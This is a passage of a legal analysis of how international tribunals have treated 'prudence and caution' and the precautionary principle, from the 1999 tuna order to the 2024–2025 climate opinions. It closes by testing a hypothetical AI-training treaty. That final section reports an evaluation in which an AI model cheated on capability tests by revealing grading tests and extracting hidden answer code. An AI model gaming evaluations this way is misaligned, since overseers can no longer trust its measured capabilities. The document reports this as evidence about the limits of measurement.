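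The Chamber's interpretation is still reasonable, since telling governments to take care while the science is unsettled sounds like a standard of diligence. Five of the Chamber's eleven judges had voted for the catch limits, and they are unlikely to have signed a description of the order that they thought was wrong. Their agreement is evidence against the view that the Tribunal had avoided the substance of precaution. It barely weakens the view that the Tribunal had avoided the question of the principle's legal status, since the Chamber was careful about status too.

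The paragraph also bears on whether "prudence and caution" expressed only the ordinary caution of interim relief. A state owes due diligence whether or not anyone has taken it to court. On the Chamber's reading, recital 77 restated a duty the three countries already had rather than creating a temporary one for the proceedings.

In paragraph 132 the Chamber cited only the tuna order, but the Land Reclamation order of 2003 would have been a better precedent. In that order the Tribunal held that Singapore's works had to be assessed because they might harm the sea, which is close to the Chamber's reasoning about plausible risks.

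### A trend, and half a sentence from Pulp Mills

In paragraph 135 the Chamber observed that a growing number of treaties and other instruments contain the precautionary approach, many of them in the words of Principle 15, and that this "has initiated a trend towards making this approach part of customary international law". The Chamber chose not to say that the approach was already a customary rule, although in paragraph 145 it wrote that states have "a general obligation under customary international law" to carry out environmental impact assessments.

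Wolfrum could sign this without contradicting his 2001 opinion, in which he called the customary status of precaution "still a matter of discussion". The Chamber also said nothing about a reversed burden of proof, the version of the principle he had objected to.

The Chamber found support for the trend in paragraph 164 of the ICJ's 2010 judgment in the Pulp Mills case, in which Argentina complained about a pulp mill that Uruguay had authorised on the river between them. The Chamber quoted the ICJ's remark that "a precautionary approach may be relevant" in interpreting and applying the two countries' 1975 treaty protecting the river. It suggested reading this remark in light of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires interpreters to consider other relevant rules of international law that apply between the parties. If the ICJ counted precaution among those rules, it was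 treating precaution as law.

The Chamber quoted only the first part of the ICJ's sentence. Argentina had argued that the treaty's precautionary approach required Uruguay to show that the mill would do no significant damage. The quoted words are a concession at the start of the ICJ's answer, and the sentence's main point is that precaution still does not reverse the burden of proof. The full paragraph therefore modestly supports using precaution to interpret a treaty, but it is much firmer authority against the strong version that Ireland had relied on in the MOX Plant case. The Chamber did not mention the second half of the sentence, perhaps because nobody had asked it about proof.

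### The fisheries opinion of 2015

In April 2015 the full Tribunal gave an advisory opinion to the Sub-Regional Fisheries Commission, a body of seven West African states. The Tribunal advised that the members must base their conservation measures on the best scientific evidence available to them and, when that evidence is insufficient, apply the precautionary approach. It based the duty to apply that approach on the members' regional convention on access to their fishing grounds.

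The opinion dealt with fish stocks for which data were poor, which is as close to the facts of the 1999 tuna order as an advisory opinion is likely to come. The judges cited that order, but they did so for recital 70, which treats conserving marine life as an element in protecting the marine environment. Since the regional convention already required precaution, they did not need to decide whether customary law also required it, or what "prudence and caution" had meant. Their opinion shows that the Tribunal was by then quite comfortable using the word "precautionary" when a treaty used it.

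### The climate opinion of 2024

The Tribunal gave its next advisory opinion to a commission of small island states, which had asked what UNCLOS requires of states on climate change. In its answer of 21 May, ITLOS (2024) held that greenhouse gas emissions count as pollution of the marine environment, and that states must take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control it. States do not need scientific certainty to decide which measures are necessary, and where certainty is lacking they "must apply the precautionary approach".

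That verb is stronger than anything in the orders of 1999 to 2003, and this time no regulation or regional convention supported it. The Tribunal acknowledged that UNCLOS does not mention precaution, but found the approach "implicit in the very notion of pollution", because pollution includes potential harmful effects. In 2011 the Chamber had found precaution implicit in an order of the Tribunal. By finding it implicit in the treaty itself, the 2024 opinion gave litigants a much stronger basis for invoking it.

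But the treaty's definition requires actual or "likely" harm, and "likely" is a stricter standard than "potential". Wolfrum had relied on that definition in 2001 to reach the opposite result. The Tribunal's 2024 reading is generous, though it suits a treaty that requires states to prevent pollution before it happens. The reading does not extend to overfishing, because catching too many tuna is not pollution. A state that wanted precaution in a new tuna dispute would have to base it on the articles on conservation, as Laing did in 1999, or on due diligence.

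The Tribunal then repeated the Chamber's point about due diligence, with two changes. The Chamber had written about the due diligence "of sponsoring States", but the Tribunal ended its quotation just before those words and applied the statement to every state party to UNCLOS. It also widened what counts as a failure. In 2011 a state fell short if it disregarded the risks, but in 2024 a state falls short if it "did not adequately account for" them, even if the evidence on the probability and severity of harm is insufficient.

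On customary law, the Tribunal only quoted the Chamber's sentence about a trend and did not say whether that trend had advanced since 2011. In these passages on precaution, it cited paragraphs 131 and 135 of the earlier opinion but not paragraph 132, so the tuna order was no longer part of the argument.

The Tribunal also had little need for the precautionary approach in the climate opinion. It treated the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on the subject, as the best available science, and concluded from them that emissions pose a high risk of harm. It wrote that precaution was "all the more necessary" because the best available science showed the damage could be serious and irreversible. That reason rests on what scientists know, so the opinion reveals less about what precaution adds than a case in which the experts contradict each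 other, as they did over the tuna.

### The International Court of Justice in 2025

The ICJ answered a broader question from the UN General Assembly on 23 July 2025. The structure of its opinion, circulated as the UN General Assembly's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), gives the clearest indication of where precaution now stands. The judges placed two duties under the heading of customary law, to prevent significant harm to the environment and to cooperate in protecting it. They dealt with precaution separately, under "other principles", alongside sustainable development and equity, and concluded that these are "guiding principles for the interpretation and application" of the rules that bind states. They excluded the "polluter pays" principle, holding that it was not part of the applicable law.

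The ICJ described the duty to cooperate as a rule "whose customary character has been established", citing recital 82 of the MOX Plant order among its references. The phrase "prudence and caution" appears in recital 84 of the same order. An interim order of the Tribunal can evidently help to establish custom when the judges state plainly that a rule is part of general international law, as they did for cooperation in 2001. They had never said this about precaution, and the ICJ did not cite the tuna order in its passages on precaution.

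The ICJ adopted the Chamber's paragraph 131. It agreed that a state fails in its due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". Like the Tribunal in 2024, it ended its quotation before the words "of sponsoring States", and this time the statement became part of a duty that every state owes under customary law. The precautionary approach or principle, "where applicable", guides states in determining what that duty requires. The judges used both "approach" and "principle" throughout, without choosing between them.

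The ICJ chose its verbs cautiously. States "are required to" take appropriate measures where reliable scientific evidence shows a risk of significant harm. Where the science is uncertain, they "should" not refrain from or delay preventive action, whereas the Tribunal had written "must" a year earlier. The difference may be only a matter of drafting, because the ICJ went on to say that disregarding plausible risks breaches due diligence, but anyone who cites the opinion for a strict duty to act under uncertainty will have to address the difference.

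*Climate*, a page from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), says that, according to the opinion, the precautionary principle "applies in full". This overstates the passage, which says the principle guides states where it is applicable.

The ICJ's opinion also uses the phrase from 1999. In paragraph 286, the judges discussed technologies that can prevent or reduce harm, and wrote that when these "pose further risks, States are expected to use them with prudence and caution". They cited no source for this, and discussed the precautionary approach seven paragraphs later, under its own heading. They may have borrowed the phrase from the Tribunal or simply found it natural. In either case, it describes how a careful state behaves as part of due diligence, which agrees with the Chamber's reading of recital 77. The ICJ applied it to risks created by the technologies used to prevent or reduce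 harm, a danger the tuna order did not raise.

The ICJ's opinion was unanimous. According to UCLouvain's *ICJ, Advisory Opinion of 23 July 2025*, that had happened only five times in the court's 29 advisory opinions, yet the judges attached twelve separate opinions. Judge Hilary Charlesworth wrote hers to emphasise and clarify the role of the precautionary principle, which she related to the duty to assess environmental impacts.

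The Inter-American Court of Human Rights also issued an advisory opinion on climate change in July 2025. A fourth request, made by the Pan African Lawyers Union in May 2025, was still pending before the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights in August 2026, according to IGSD's *International Environmental Law and Policy 6th Ed Supplement Climate Change AOs* (2026).

### Whether precaution is now custom

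Neither the Tribunal nor the ICJ called precaution a rule of customary law in its own right in any of these opinions. The ICJ had a good opportunity to do so in 2025, when it had Principle 15 before it and many states argued about precaution, but it treated precaution only as a guiding principle. *Environmental Disputes*, a study of the ICJ's environmental cases, argues that the court's caution has limited its ability to develop the precautionary principle, and the 2025 opinion fits that description fairly well.

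Whether precaution is a separate customary rule matters less than it did in 1999, because the duty to prevent significant harm is custom, and precaution helps to determine what that duty requires. A state that ignores a plausible risk of significant environmental harm can therefore break customary law even though precaution is not a separate customary rule. Foster's working paper on the ICJ's opinion, *Principles of International Environmental Law, including CBDR*, describes the principles as guides to interpreting treaties and determining what custom requires. She suggests that a court might date the start of a state's duty to prevent climate harm from the time when prudent states would have acted despite the remaining uncertainty, though nobody has tested this use.

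A guiding principle still gives an applicant less than a rule would, because it can only guide how another duty is applied. The duty to prevent harm arises only if there is a risk of significant harm to the environment. The ICJ, following the Tribunal, measured risk by combining how probable or foreseeable the harm is with how severe it would be. A small chance of a catastrophe may therefore require as much diligence as a large chance of moderate damage. Neither court said how small the chance can be before indications of risk stop being plausible.

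### Duties of states and the test for interim measures

All of these opinions describe what a state must do, whereas a court applying article 290 of UNCLOS must decide whether it may restrain a state before hearing the full case. A government must take "plausible indications of potential risks" into account. That does not mean a court may stop the government's activity on the same evidence, and none of the judges said it could.

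The climate opinions and article 290 use "urgency" in different senses, which is easy to miss. In 2024 the Tribunal listed "the urgency involved" among the factors that determine how much diligence a state owes, and Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal commentary, lists urgency beside precaution among the factors that have emerged from the climate opinions. In this sense urgency concerns how quickly a state should deal with a danger, whereas under article 290 it concerns whether the applicant can wait for the arbitral panel. Climate change is urgent in the first sense, but a particular power station might run for another four months without making any difference that a court could identify.

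The opinions also do not address the burden of proof. Advisory proceedings have no applicant with a case to prove. The ICJ's opinion comes closest to shifting the burden, by requiring states outside the climate treaties to demonstrate that their policies satisfy their customary duties. The judges discussed that requirement under the relationship between treaties and custom, and did not derive it from precaution. Pulp Mills remains the better guide to proof in a contested environmental case, and it favours the respondent.

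Even so, an applicant for interim measures has a stronger case than Australia and New Zealand had in 1999. It must identify a right worth preserving, and it can now cite both the Tribunal and the ICJ to argue that its neighbour owes it diligence even when harm is uncertain. It can also partly answer the objection that defeated Ireland, which Treves thought had not produced sufficiently focused evidence. The ICJ wrote that due diligence requires states to "actively pursue the scientific information necessary" to assess the probability and seriousness of harm, so far as their capabilities allow. A government that has never studied the risk therefore has weak grounds for objecting that the applicant has too little evidence.

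This helps most with requests for information, monitoring or a joint study, because a diligent state should be arranging these anyway. The Tribunal had already ordered such measures in 2001 and 2003. It helps much less with requests to halt an activity. In the 2024 opinion the Tribunal called the required standard of diligence "stringent" and the risk high, but it also said that the duty to prevent, reduce and control pollution "does not entail the immediate cessation" of pollution from greenhouse gases. Part of its reasoning was specific to climate change, since gases already in the atmosphere would continue to do damage even if all emissions stopped. That reasoning would not apply to a request to close a single plant, but a court would still have to explain why diligence required closure when inspections or lower limits might be enough.

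## How legal scholars read the orders

The arbitral panel that declined to hear the tuna dispute in August 2000 also revoked the Tribunal's measures, so they were in force for only about a year. Scholars writing since then agree on nearly all the facts but disagree about whether the judges applied precaution, whether they thought it was binding, and whether they needed it.

### Precaution under another name

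Röben (2002), in *The Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases*, made the boldest claim, that the Tribunal had relied on precaution "as a norm of international law", although the judges never said so. He pointed out that Australia and New Zealand had based their requests on precaution and that Japan had denied its relevance. The judges did not address that disagreement, but they treated the conservation of fish as part of protecting the environment, called for prudence and caution, and referred to the scientific uncertainty about how to conserve the stock. Röben regarded such uncertainty as the central premise of the precautionary approach and concluded that the judges had used the concept.

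Röben's argument establishes only part of his conclusion, because it shows that the judges reasoned much as a precautionary court would, but not that they regarded precaution as law. Article 290 lets a court prescribe any measures it considers appropriate, without finding that another rule requires caution. Röben also wrote that the reversal of the burden of proof is based on this premise of uncertainty, but he identified nothing in the order that reverses the burden.

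Röben's account of the MOX Plant case creates another difficulty. He accepted that the Tribunal did not use the precautionary approach there, and said it had done so in the tuna cases because nobody disputed the threat and the Tribunal's preferred solution was evident. But if precaution applies only where the danger is agreed and the remedy is obvious, it is of little use. Röben could answer that Principle 15 also requires a threat, and that the scientists disagreed about whether the existing catch limits were working. His account is harder to reconcile with his statement that both cases show the precautionary principle generating specific obligations.

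Other writers reach a similar conclusion with less argument. Schiffman, in *The Precautionary Approach at the International Tribunal* (2005), called the tuna cases "a rare judicial pronouncement" on applying the precautionary principle and found "reasoned judicial guidance" in them. "Reasoned" seems generous, given Hayashi's complaint in *The Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* (2000) that the judges' reasoning was hard to follow because they listed factors without indicating any causal links.

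*Precautionary Principle/Approach and the United Nations Convention*, a book chapter from about two decades after the order, is more cautious. It says the judges "hinted broadly" at a requirement of precaution, and suggests that acting with prudence and caution may be equivalent to applying a precautionary approach. However, it makes the order look more precautionary than it was. It uses the word "prescribe" for the Tribunal's call for prudence and caution, although the phrase appears in the reasons and not in the six measures. It also combines this call (recital 77) with the judges' admission that they could not conclusively assess the evidence (recital 80). In the order, the call follows recitals about the depleted stock and growing catches, while the admission introduces the need for urgent measures by the Tribunal. Combining the two makes them resemble Principle 15 more closely than either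 does alone.

The same chapter credits the Tribunal with linking due diligence to precaution in the tuna cases, but the link comes from the Seabed Disputes Chamber, which read it into the order in 2011.

The chapter concludes only that one may well argue that UNCLOS now requires precaution, through its general duty to protect the marine environment. It rejects the argument that the treaty's definition of pollution already contains an early form of the idea, because no competent authority had interpreted the definition that way. The Tribunal's 2024 climate opinion did interpret it that way, so the chapter's conclusion is now too cautious for pollution, though perhaps not for overfishing. The chapter also questions whether interim proceedings are the right stage for precaution, since article 290 permits courts to order measures but does not require them to.

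### Avoidance, or a standard that does not bind

Hayashi, a law professor at Waseda University in Tokyo, wrote that the Tribunal had "carefully and deliberately avoided" any judgment on the legal status of precaution. According to his account of the pleadings, Australia and New Zealand accused Japan in diplomatic notes of 31 August 1998 of breaching customary international law, "including the precautionary principle", and Australia's agent reminded the judges of this at the hearing a year later. This supports his reading, because the judges' silence is harder to explain as a matter of drafting when they had heard a specific claim about customary law.

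The judges also had good reason not to rule on whether precaution had become customary law. Hayashi quoted David Freestone, who strongly supported the view that it had, but who described it as still "an abstract concept" and thought the task for the next century was to make it operational.

Hayashi wrote that the Tribunal clearly "did not apply a precautionary approach", because it neither ordered an immediate end to the experimental fishing nor forbade the parties' actions as the applicants had asked. This assumes that precaution requires a halt, which Principle 15 does not say. The Tribunal also restricted experimental catches. Hayashi thought that "prudence and caution" recalled article 6 of the 1995 fish stocks agreement, which requires states to be more cautious when their information is poor. If the comparison is right, the judges expressed much of the content of precaution.

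Hayashi had some involvement in the case as one of the five professors who signed a memorandum on jurisdiction that Japan submitted to the Tribunal, which he notes in a footnote to his article. But the memorandum was about which treaty governed the dispute, and anyone can check his evidence on precaution against the order.

Kwiatkowska (2000), in *Southern Bluefin Tuna (New Zealand v. Japan; Australia v. Japan)*, a case report in the *American Journal of International Law*, noted that the judges wrote in recital 77 that the parties "should" act with prudence and caution. She inferred from the word "should" that the Tribunal perceived the precautionary approach as non-binding. Hayashi, by contrast, thought the Tribunal had left the question of legal status open. Her inference also assumes that recital 77 expresses the precautionary approach, a claim Hayashi denied.

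The word "should" is not enough to show that precaution was not binding. In recital 80 the judges wrote that measures "should be taken as a matter of urgency", and then prescribed binding ones. Both that recital and the one on prudence and caution seem to use "should" for what the judges thought right, before they decided what to order. In the MOX Plant and Land Reclamation orders, issued after Kwiatkowska's report, the Tribunal wrote that prudence and caution "require" cooperation. By her method, precaution would have become binding between 1999 and 2001, yet Wolfrum wrote in 2001 that its status as customary law was still under discussion.

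Scholars have also used Shearer's remark about "considerations deriving from a precautionary approach" for opposite purposes. Lowe presented it as support for the precautionary principle. Hayashi thought it might best reflect the Tribunal's true thinking, and cited it right after denying that the Tribunal had applied precaution. On his reading, the Tribunal could prescribe a measure that derives from precautionary considerations without applying precaution. Shearer's wording allows that reading, but it is too vague to be good evidence for either side.

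### Urgency and the standard of harm

Whether precaution made a difference in 1999 depends on what the applicants had to prove. Churchill (2000), in *The Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases (New Zealand v. Japan; Australia v. Japan)*, contrasted the opinions of Treves and Vukas on urgency, and reported that Kwiatkowska, in a longer article, called the Tribunal's treatment of urgency "disquieting".

According to Hayashi's article, Japan told the judges that stopping its 1999 programme would save at most a few hundred tonnes of tuna, out of a world catch of about 16,500 tonnes a year. It had also offered to "pay back" its experimental catch if the outcome of the dispute showed that the programme had endangered the stock's recovery. Its counsel, Professor Ando, argued that a court may order interim measures only against imminent and irreparable harm. In Japan's view, damage would count as irreparable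 only if the stock could not recover from it.

Henry Burmester, counsel for Australia, replied that article 290 does not mention irreparable harm. He added that requiring such harm would be inappropriate because fisheries science is not exact enough to prove it.

The judges did not mention irreparability, and Hayashi concluded that they had tacitly accepted a less stringent standard. This supports his side of the debate because it could explain the catch limits without precaution. If the applicants had to show only that serious harm or a further decline was possible, the agreed state of the stock may have been enough to meet that standard.

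But the judges did not say why they accepted a lower standard. They may have followed the text of article 290, which refers to "serious harm", or they may have accepted Burmester's point that the science was too inexact to prove anything worse. If they asked for less proof because scientists could not supply more, they were acting on precaution, whatever they called the standard. Hayashi's explanation may therefore be less of an alternative to precaution than it appears.

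### Catch limits before the precautionary principle

Churchill's footnotes contain some of the best evidence that the tuna order was just ordinary interim relief, though none of these scholars argues this at length. He observed that the Tribunal had no evidence that the old total catch was precautionary, or that keeping to it would stop the stock from shrinking further. He also compared the order with two interim orders of the International Court of Justice from 1972, in disputes over fishing off Iceland. That court limited Britain and West Germany to their average annual catch over the previous five years, two decades before the Rio Declaration.

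Kwiatkowska's notes show that the comparison was not just a scholar's afterthought. Burmester himself relied on the 1972 orders when he asked the Tribunal to specify an annual catch. So the applicants had supplied a precedent for catch limits that did not depend on the precautionary principle. (Laing thought one might infer a precautionary approach from the court's final judgments in the Icelandic disputes, which shows how far the idea can stretch.)

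The Tribunal adopted the catch total at which negotiations had stalled, which also suggests that the judges did not choose it for its safety. According to Hayashi, the three countries agreed on 38,650 tonnes in 1985, reduced the total to 11,750 by 1989 and then left it there. New Zealand later wanted a lower total, while Japan thought the commission could raise it. Part of the disagreement was over the age at which the tuna matured, which affected how soon anyone could expect the stock to recover. Japanese scientists tended to put it at eight years, and Australian scientists at twelve or later. If Japan's estimate of the world catch was right, the limits covered only about 70 per cent of it.

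Kwiatkowska suggested that the Tribunal might well have appointed its own scientific expert if it had been deciding the merits. That would fit the view that the judges were cautious partly because they lacked time, not only because the science was unsettled.

The Tribunal's catch limits fit less well with ordinary interim caution, because they were stricter than a plain freeze. In 1972 the International Court had limited the fleets to roughly what they had been catching. A similar freeze in 1999 might have left Japan with more than its old quota of 6,065 tonnes, because its pilot programme had taken another 1,464 tonnes in 1998. The Tribunal instead returned to the old quotas, which had expired in 1997, as Röben noted, even though Japan maintained that no country was subject to a quota it had not accepted. A court could do that simply because it did not want to reward a party for acting alone.

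### A misreading of the MOX Plant order

The Lexpera article misreads recital 75 of the MOX Plant order as the Tribunal's own finding that the precautionary principle did not apply. The judges were only reporting the United Kingdom's argument. The mistake is easy to make because the judges began their recitals with "Considering that" both when summarising a party's case and when giving their own reasons.

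The Tribunal expressed no view on the precautionary principle in its 2001 order. Misreading the order as a finding that the principle did not apply "on the facts" would change the debate, because such a finding would suggest that the principle could apply on other facts. It would also mean that the Tribunal had discussed precaution by name in its own reasoning, so nobody could claim that it had avoided the subject.

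*Precautionary Principle in the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea*, an article that treats the 1999 order as the first international judicial decision to employ precaution, also goes too far in saying that the MOX Plant order set a "clear threshold" to avoid overusing the precautionary approach. The judges stated a threshold for urgency, but they did not connect it with overuse of precaution. The threshold was also unclear, because the English and French texts set different ones. Röben's statement that the Tribunal "did not use" the precautionary approach is more accurate, because it does not imply that the Tribunal ruled on the approach.

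### The three readings against the evidence

The table compares the three readings with five pieces of evidence that any account of "prudence and caution" has to deal with.

| Evidence | Application without the name | Deliberate avoidance | Ordinary interim caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The Tribunal dropped the request about the precautionary principle** | Needs another reason, such as vagueness | Explains it well | Explains the omission, but not why recital 77 echoes the request |
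| **It capped catches without resolving the science** | Explains it well | Needs a lower standard of harm | Explains it through the 1972 orders, but not the return to expired quotas |
| **It refused to stop the MOX plant** | Explains it if the applicant must first provide focused evidence | Explains the silence about precaution, but not the refusal | Explains it by the lack of urgency |
| **It did not reverse the burden of proof** | Explains it only for the mild version | Explains it | Explains it |
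| **The 2011 opinion found precaution implicit in the tuna order** | Explains it well | Explains why the Chamber left customary status open, but not the link it drew | Leaves it unexplained |

The Tribunal did not reverse the burden of proof, but this is consistent with all three readings and mainly counts against the view that it applied the strong version of precaution. The refusal in the MOX Plant case also does little to distinguish the three readings, because a court that takes precaution seriously can still reject a request that is not urgent.

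The dropped request and the catch limits are more informative, and they favour different readings. It is hard to explain why the judges replaced the applicants' legal term with "prudence and caution" unless some of them wanted to avoid it. But that does not explain why they limited fishing while admitting that they could not conclusively assess the evidence. Anyone who accepts the avoidance reading needs another reason for the limits, most obviously a mild form of precaution or the kind of interim caution that the International Court showed in 1972.

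The 2011 opinion supports reading the phrase as precaution rather than interim caution, but Röben, Hayashi, Kwiatkowska and Churchill wrote about a decade before it. Someone who prefers the third reading could answer that the Chamber turned a phrase meant for one interim order into a general standard. That is possible, although five members of the Chamber had voted for the catch limits.

The application and avoidance readings explain the evidence better together than either does alone. If the judges acted on the mild version of precaution but left its legal status open, that would explain the dropped request, the catch limits and the Chamber's reading in 2011. This does not prove the combined reading, because ordinary interim caution could, with few added assumptions, explain everything except the 2011 opinion.

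### How much of the disagreement is verbal

Hayashi and Röben describe the tuna order in almost the same way. Both mention the link between fish and the marine environment, the depleted stock, the scientific uncertainty and the call for prudence and caution. Yet Röben concluded that the Tribunal applied precaution because it restricted fishing despite scientific doubt, while Hayashi, who expected a precautionary court to stop the fishing, concluded that it did not.

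Much of the dispute is therefore about what "precaution" means. Hayashi is right if it requires a halt or a reversed burden of proof. If it requires only that doubt should not delay reasonable measures, Röben is right about what the judges did, though not necessarily about why. Wolfrum and Treves likewise disagreed partly over definitions.

Scholars disagree in substance about the legal status the Tribunal gave precaution. Röben thought the Tribunal had treated it as a norm of international law, Kwiatkowska thought the Tribunal had treated it as non-binding, and Hayashi thought the Tribunal had not decided. Hayashi's reading is the strongest. The judges heard a claim that precaution was customary law but did not rule on it, and Treves wrote at the time that they were reluctant to do so.

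Newer work, such as Foster's working paper, deals with the status of precaution through the climate opinions instead of an interim order about tuna.

It is also unclear whether the judges would have limited the catches without precautionary reasoning. Treves thought the applicants could not have shown urgency without it. But the 1972 orders suggest that a court could limit fishing without the precautionary principle, at least when it had recent catches to use as a baseline. The answer depends on how much proof of harm the judges in 1999 would have required if they had not been willing to act on uncertain science, so a definition of precaution cannot settle it.

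## What the standard could support in a dispute over halting AI training

The Tribunal could limit tuna catches because Australia, Japan and New Zealand had all joined UNCLOS, which provides for binding settlement of disputes about the sea. A state that wanted a court to halt the training of an artificial intelligence (AI) model would need a comparable treaty. Article 290 applies to disputes under UNCLOS, and AI training takes place in data centres on land, with no obvious connection to fish or marine pollution. Even if the model were very dangerous, a tribunal would need jurisdiction over the case before the applicant could rely on "prudence and caution".

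### Which tribunal could hear the case

States could try to give ITLOS that power by treaty. The Tribunal's Statute extends its jurisdiction to matters provided for in "any other agreement which confers jurisdiction on the Tribunal", as Becker (2013) noted in *Sustainable Fisheries and the Obligations of Flag and Coastal States*. But a respondent could reasonably object that article 288 of UNCLOS mentions only agreements related to the purposes of UNCLOS. The Tribunal's Rules set the same condition for advisory opinions. Becker thought that a West African fisheries convention met it squarely, which would be hard to argue for an AI treaty.

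Drafters would do better to name the International Court of Justice (ICJ) or an arbitral panel. Article 290 would not apply in that case, so they would have to write the interim powers into the treaty.

Human rights law offers another route. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that the precautionary principle already obliges states to regulate AI that might threaten human extinction. The paper acknowledges that "it might be problematic to find an international tribunal with jurisdiction" to apply the principle to AI under other areas of law, so it turns to the bodies that hear complaints about the right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee, for example, has considered a complaint about rising seas that might threaten lives 10 to 15 years later.

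The danger therefore need not be imminent. But the duty Druzin and colleagues derive from the right to life is to license, supervise and regulate dangerous activities, and they leave the form of AI regulation to others. A claimant might persuade a human rights body that a state's AI laws are inadequate and still be far from obtaining an order to stop a particular training run.

### No binding trigger so far

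As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement appears to require a halt to AI training at a defined threshold. The closest text is probably the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which Druzin and colleagues describe as the first binding treaty on the technology's risks. Its article 16 requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The article concerns uses of AI, not training, and a government that makes the assessment and decides against a ban has complied.

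The two leading AI powers show little interest in going further. The presidents of the United States and China agreed in November 2026 that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither side included this in a written statement after the talks. Donald Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports that both governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

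On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced that the company would voluntarily delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). He also called for federal legislation in the United States, because he thought voluntary measures were not enough. Another government could not enforce such a promise in an international court unless the company's own state had adopted it.

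Many treaties have been proposed. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) set out a "Moratorium Threshold" for computing power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, has drafted a stricter agreement. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the limits in FLOP, the number of calculations that go into a model. Training above 10²² FLOP would require monitoring, further training of an existing model would be illegal above 10²³, and any training would be illegal above 10²⁴. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) presented the proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and conceded that the political will for it does not yet exist.

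Others would rely more on institutions or hardware. *new ai safety treaty paper out*, a forum post announcing a review of treaty proposals, recommends a network of national AI safety institutes that could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Völkerrechtsblog published an argument for a dedicated international body, starting from China's July 2025 proposal to create one. The Nautilus article describes a plan from October 2026 to stop production, for perhaps ten years, of chips that can train new models and to make chips that can only run existing ones. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) starts with the more basic question of whether states should use international law to govern AI at all.

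### Four uses of the phrase

If a treaty gave a tribunal jurisdiction, lawyers could cite "prudence and caution" for four purposes. The table ranks these purposes by how much legal authority supports each one.

| Use of the phrase | Best authority | Order it could justify |
|---|---|---|
| **Guidance on the parties' conduct** | The Tribunal's own orders | Talks, exchange of test results |
| **Content of due diligence** | The Seabed Disputes Chamber's 2011 reading of the tuna order | Risk assessment, monitoring, independent testing, safeguards |
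| **A way of judging urgency** | Treves's separate opinion in the tuna cases | A temporary limit or a pause in one training run |
| **A free-standing duty to stop** | None | None |

Guidance on conduct ranks first because this is how the Tribunal used "prudence and caution". A court could tell two governments to exchange test results and warn each other before large training runs without deciding whose scientists were right. Such an order might achieve little because it would require so little of either government.

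A unanimous chamber supported the due diligence reading, and the ICJ later adopted the same standard of "plausible indications" of risk, though without relying on the tuna order. Extending the standard from the environment to AI is difficult. Druzin and colleagues cite recital 77 of the tuna order and the Chamber's opinion to argue that states must act on uncertain threats from AI. They rely on scholars who think the precautionary principle has a role beyond environmental law, but they also note the opposite view in their footnotes. Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that general international law confines the principle to the environment, and a World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that the debate over its legal status was ongoing. A treaty that expressly required due diligence in AI development would make this argument unnecessary.

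An applicant seeking a halt most needs the standard's support in showing urgency, because it is asking the court to restrain someone before the evidence is complete. The standard gives much weaker support on this point. Treves said that only a precautionary approach made the tuna cases urgent. Recital 80 of the order fits his view, but his colleagues did not adopt that view in their reasons.

No authority has derived a free-standing duty to stop an activity from the phrase "prudence and caution." The Tribunal wrote in 2001 that prudence and caution "require" cooperation, but it let the nuclear fuel plant open. Druzin and colleagues cite that passage for a duty to cooperate over AI, which it supports well enough, but it is poor authority for a halt. They also recommend the strong version of precaution for AI, arguing that developers ought to understand their products before selling them. This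 is an argument for changing the law, since they concede that the strong version lacks sufficient international support.

Precaution may be more useful to a government that has already halted AI training by its own developers. If another state complained that the halt broke trade rules, the government could argue that it acted in good faith on a minority scientific opinion "coming from qualified and respected sources". The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body accepted in a dispute over hormones in beef that governments may do this. Druzin and colleagues regard this as the weaker interpretation of the principle. More case law supports it than supports the strong interpretation.

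### A treaty with a 24-hour trigger

Suppose a group of states agrees by treaty to halt the training of any model whose 50% time horizon passes 24 hours. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Disputes under the treaty go to an arbitral panel, and until the panel forms, a court has interim powers copied from article 290. State A thinks a company in State B is training a model that has passed the limit.

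A real evaluation suggests that the trigger is less precise than it looks. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried in June 2026 to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard setup. In some cases it hid code in its interim answers that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's result depended mostly on how it scored the cheating attempts.

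| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Against a 24-hour trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Count it as failure (METR's standard method)** | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below, but the interval includes 24 |
| **Discard the attempts** | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above, but the interval includes 24 |
| **Count it as success** | Over 270 hours | None given | Far above, and outside the range METR considers reliable |

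METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded, from other test scores and the general trend, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. So an evaluator can be fairly confident about a model's capabilities and yet be unable to say whether it has passed a numerical limit.

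By a rough calculation, the chance that the true horizon exceeds 24 hours is about 12 per cent if METR counts cheating as failure and about 90 per cent if it discards the cheating attempts. This calculation assumes that METR's intervals are statements of probability and that the distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. METR made neither assumption.

A court that followed the English text of the MOX Plant order, which requires harmful action to be "likely", would refuse a halt at a probability of 12 per cent and could grant one at 90. Under the French text, or Mensah's "credible possibility", even 12 per cent might be enough. Reversing the burden of proof would lead to a halt under either method, because State B cannot show that the horizon is below 24 hours when both intervals extend well past that.

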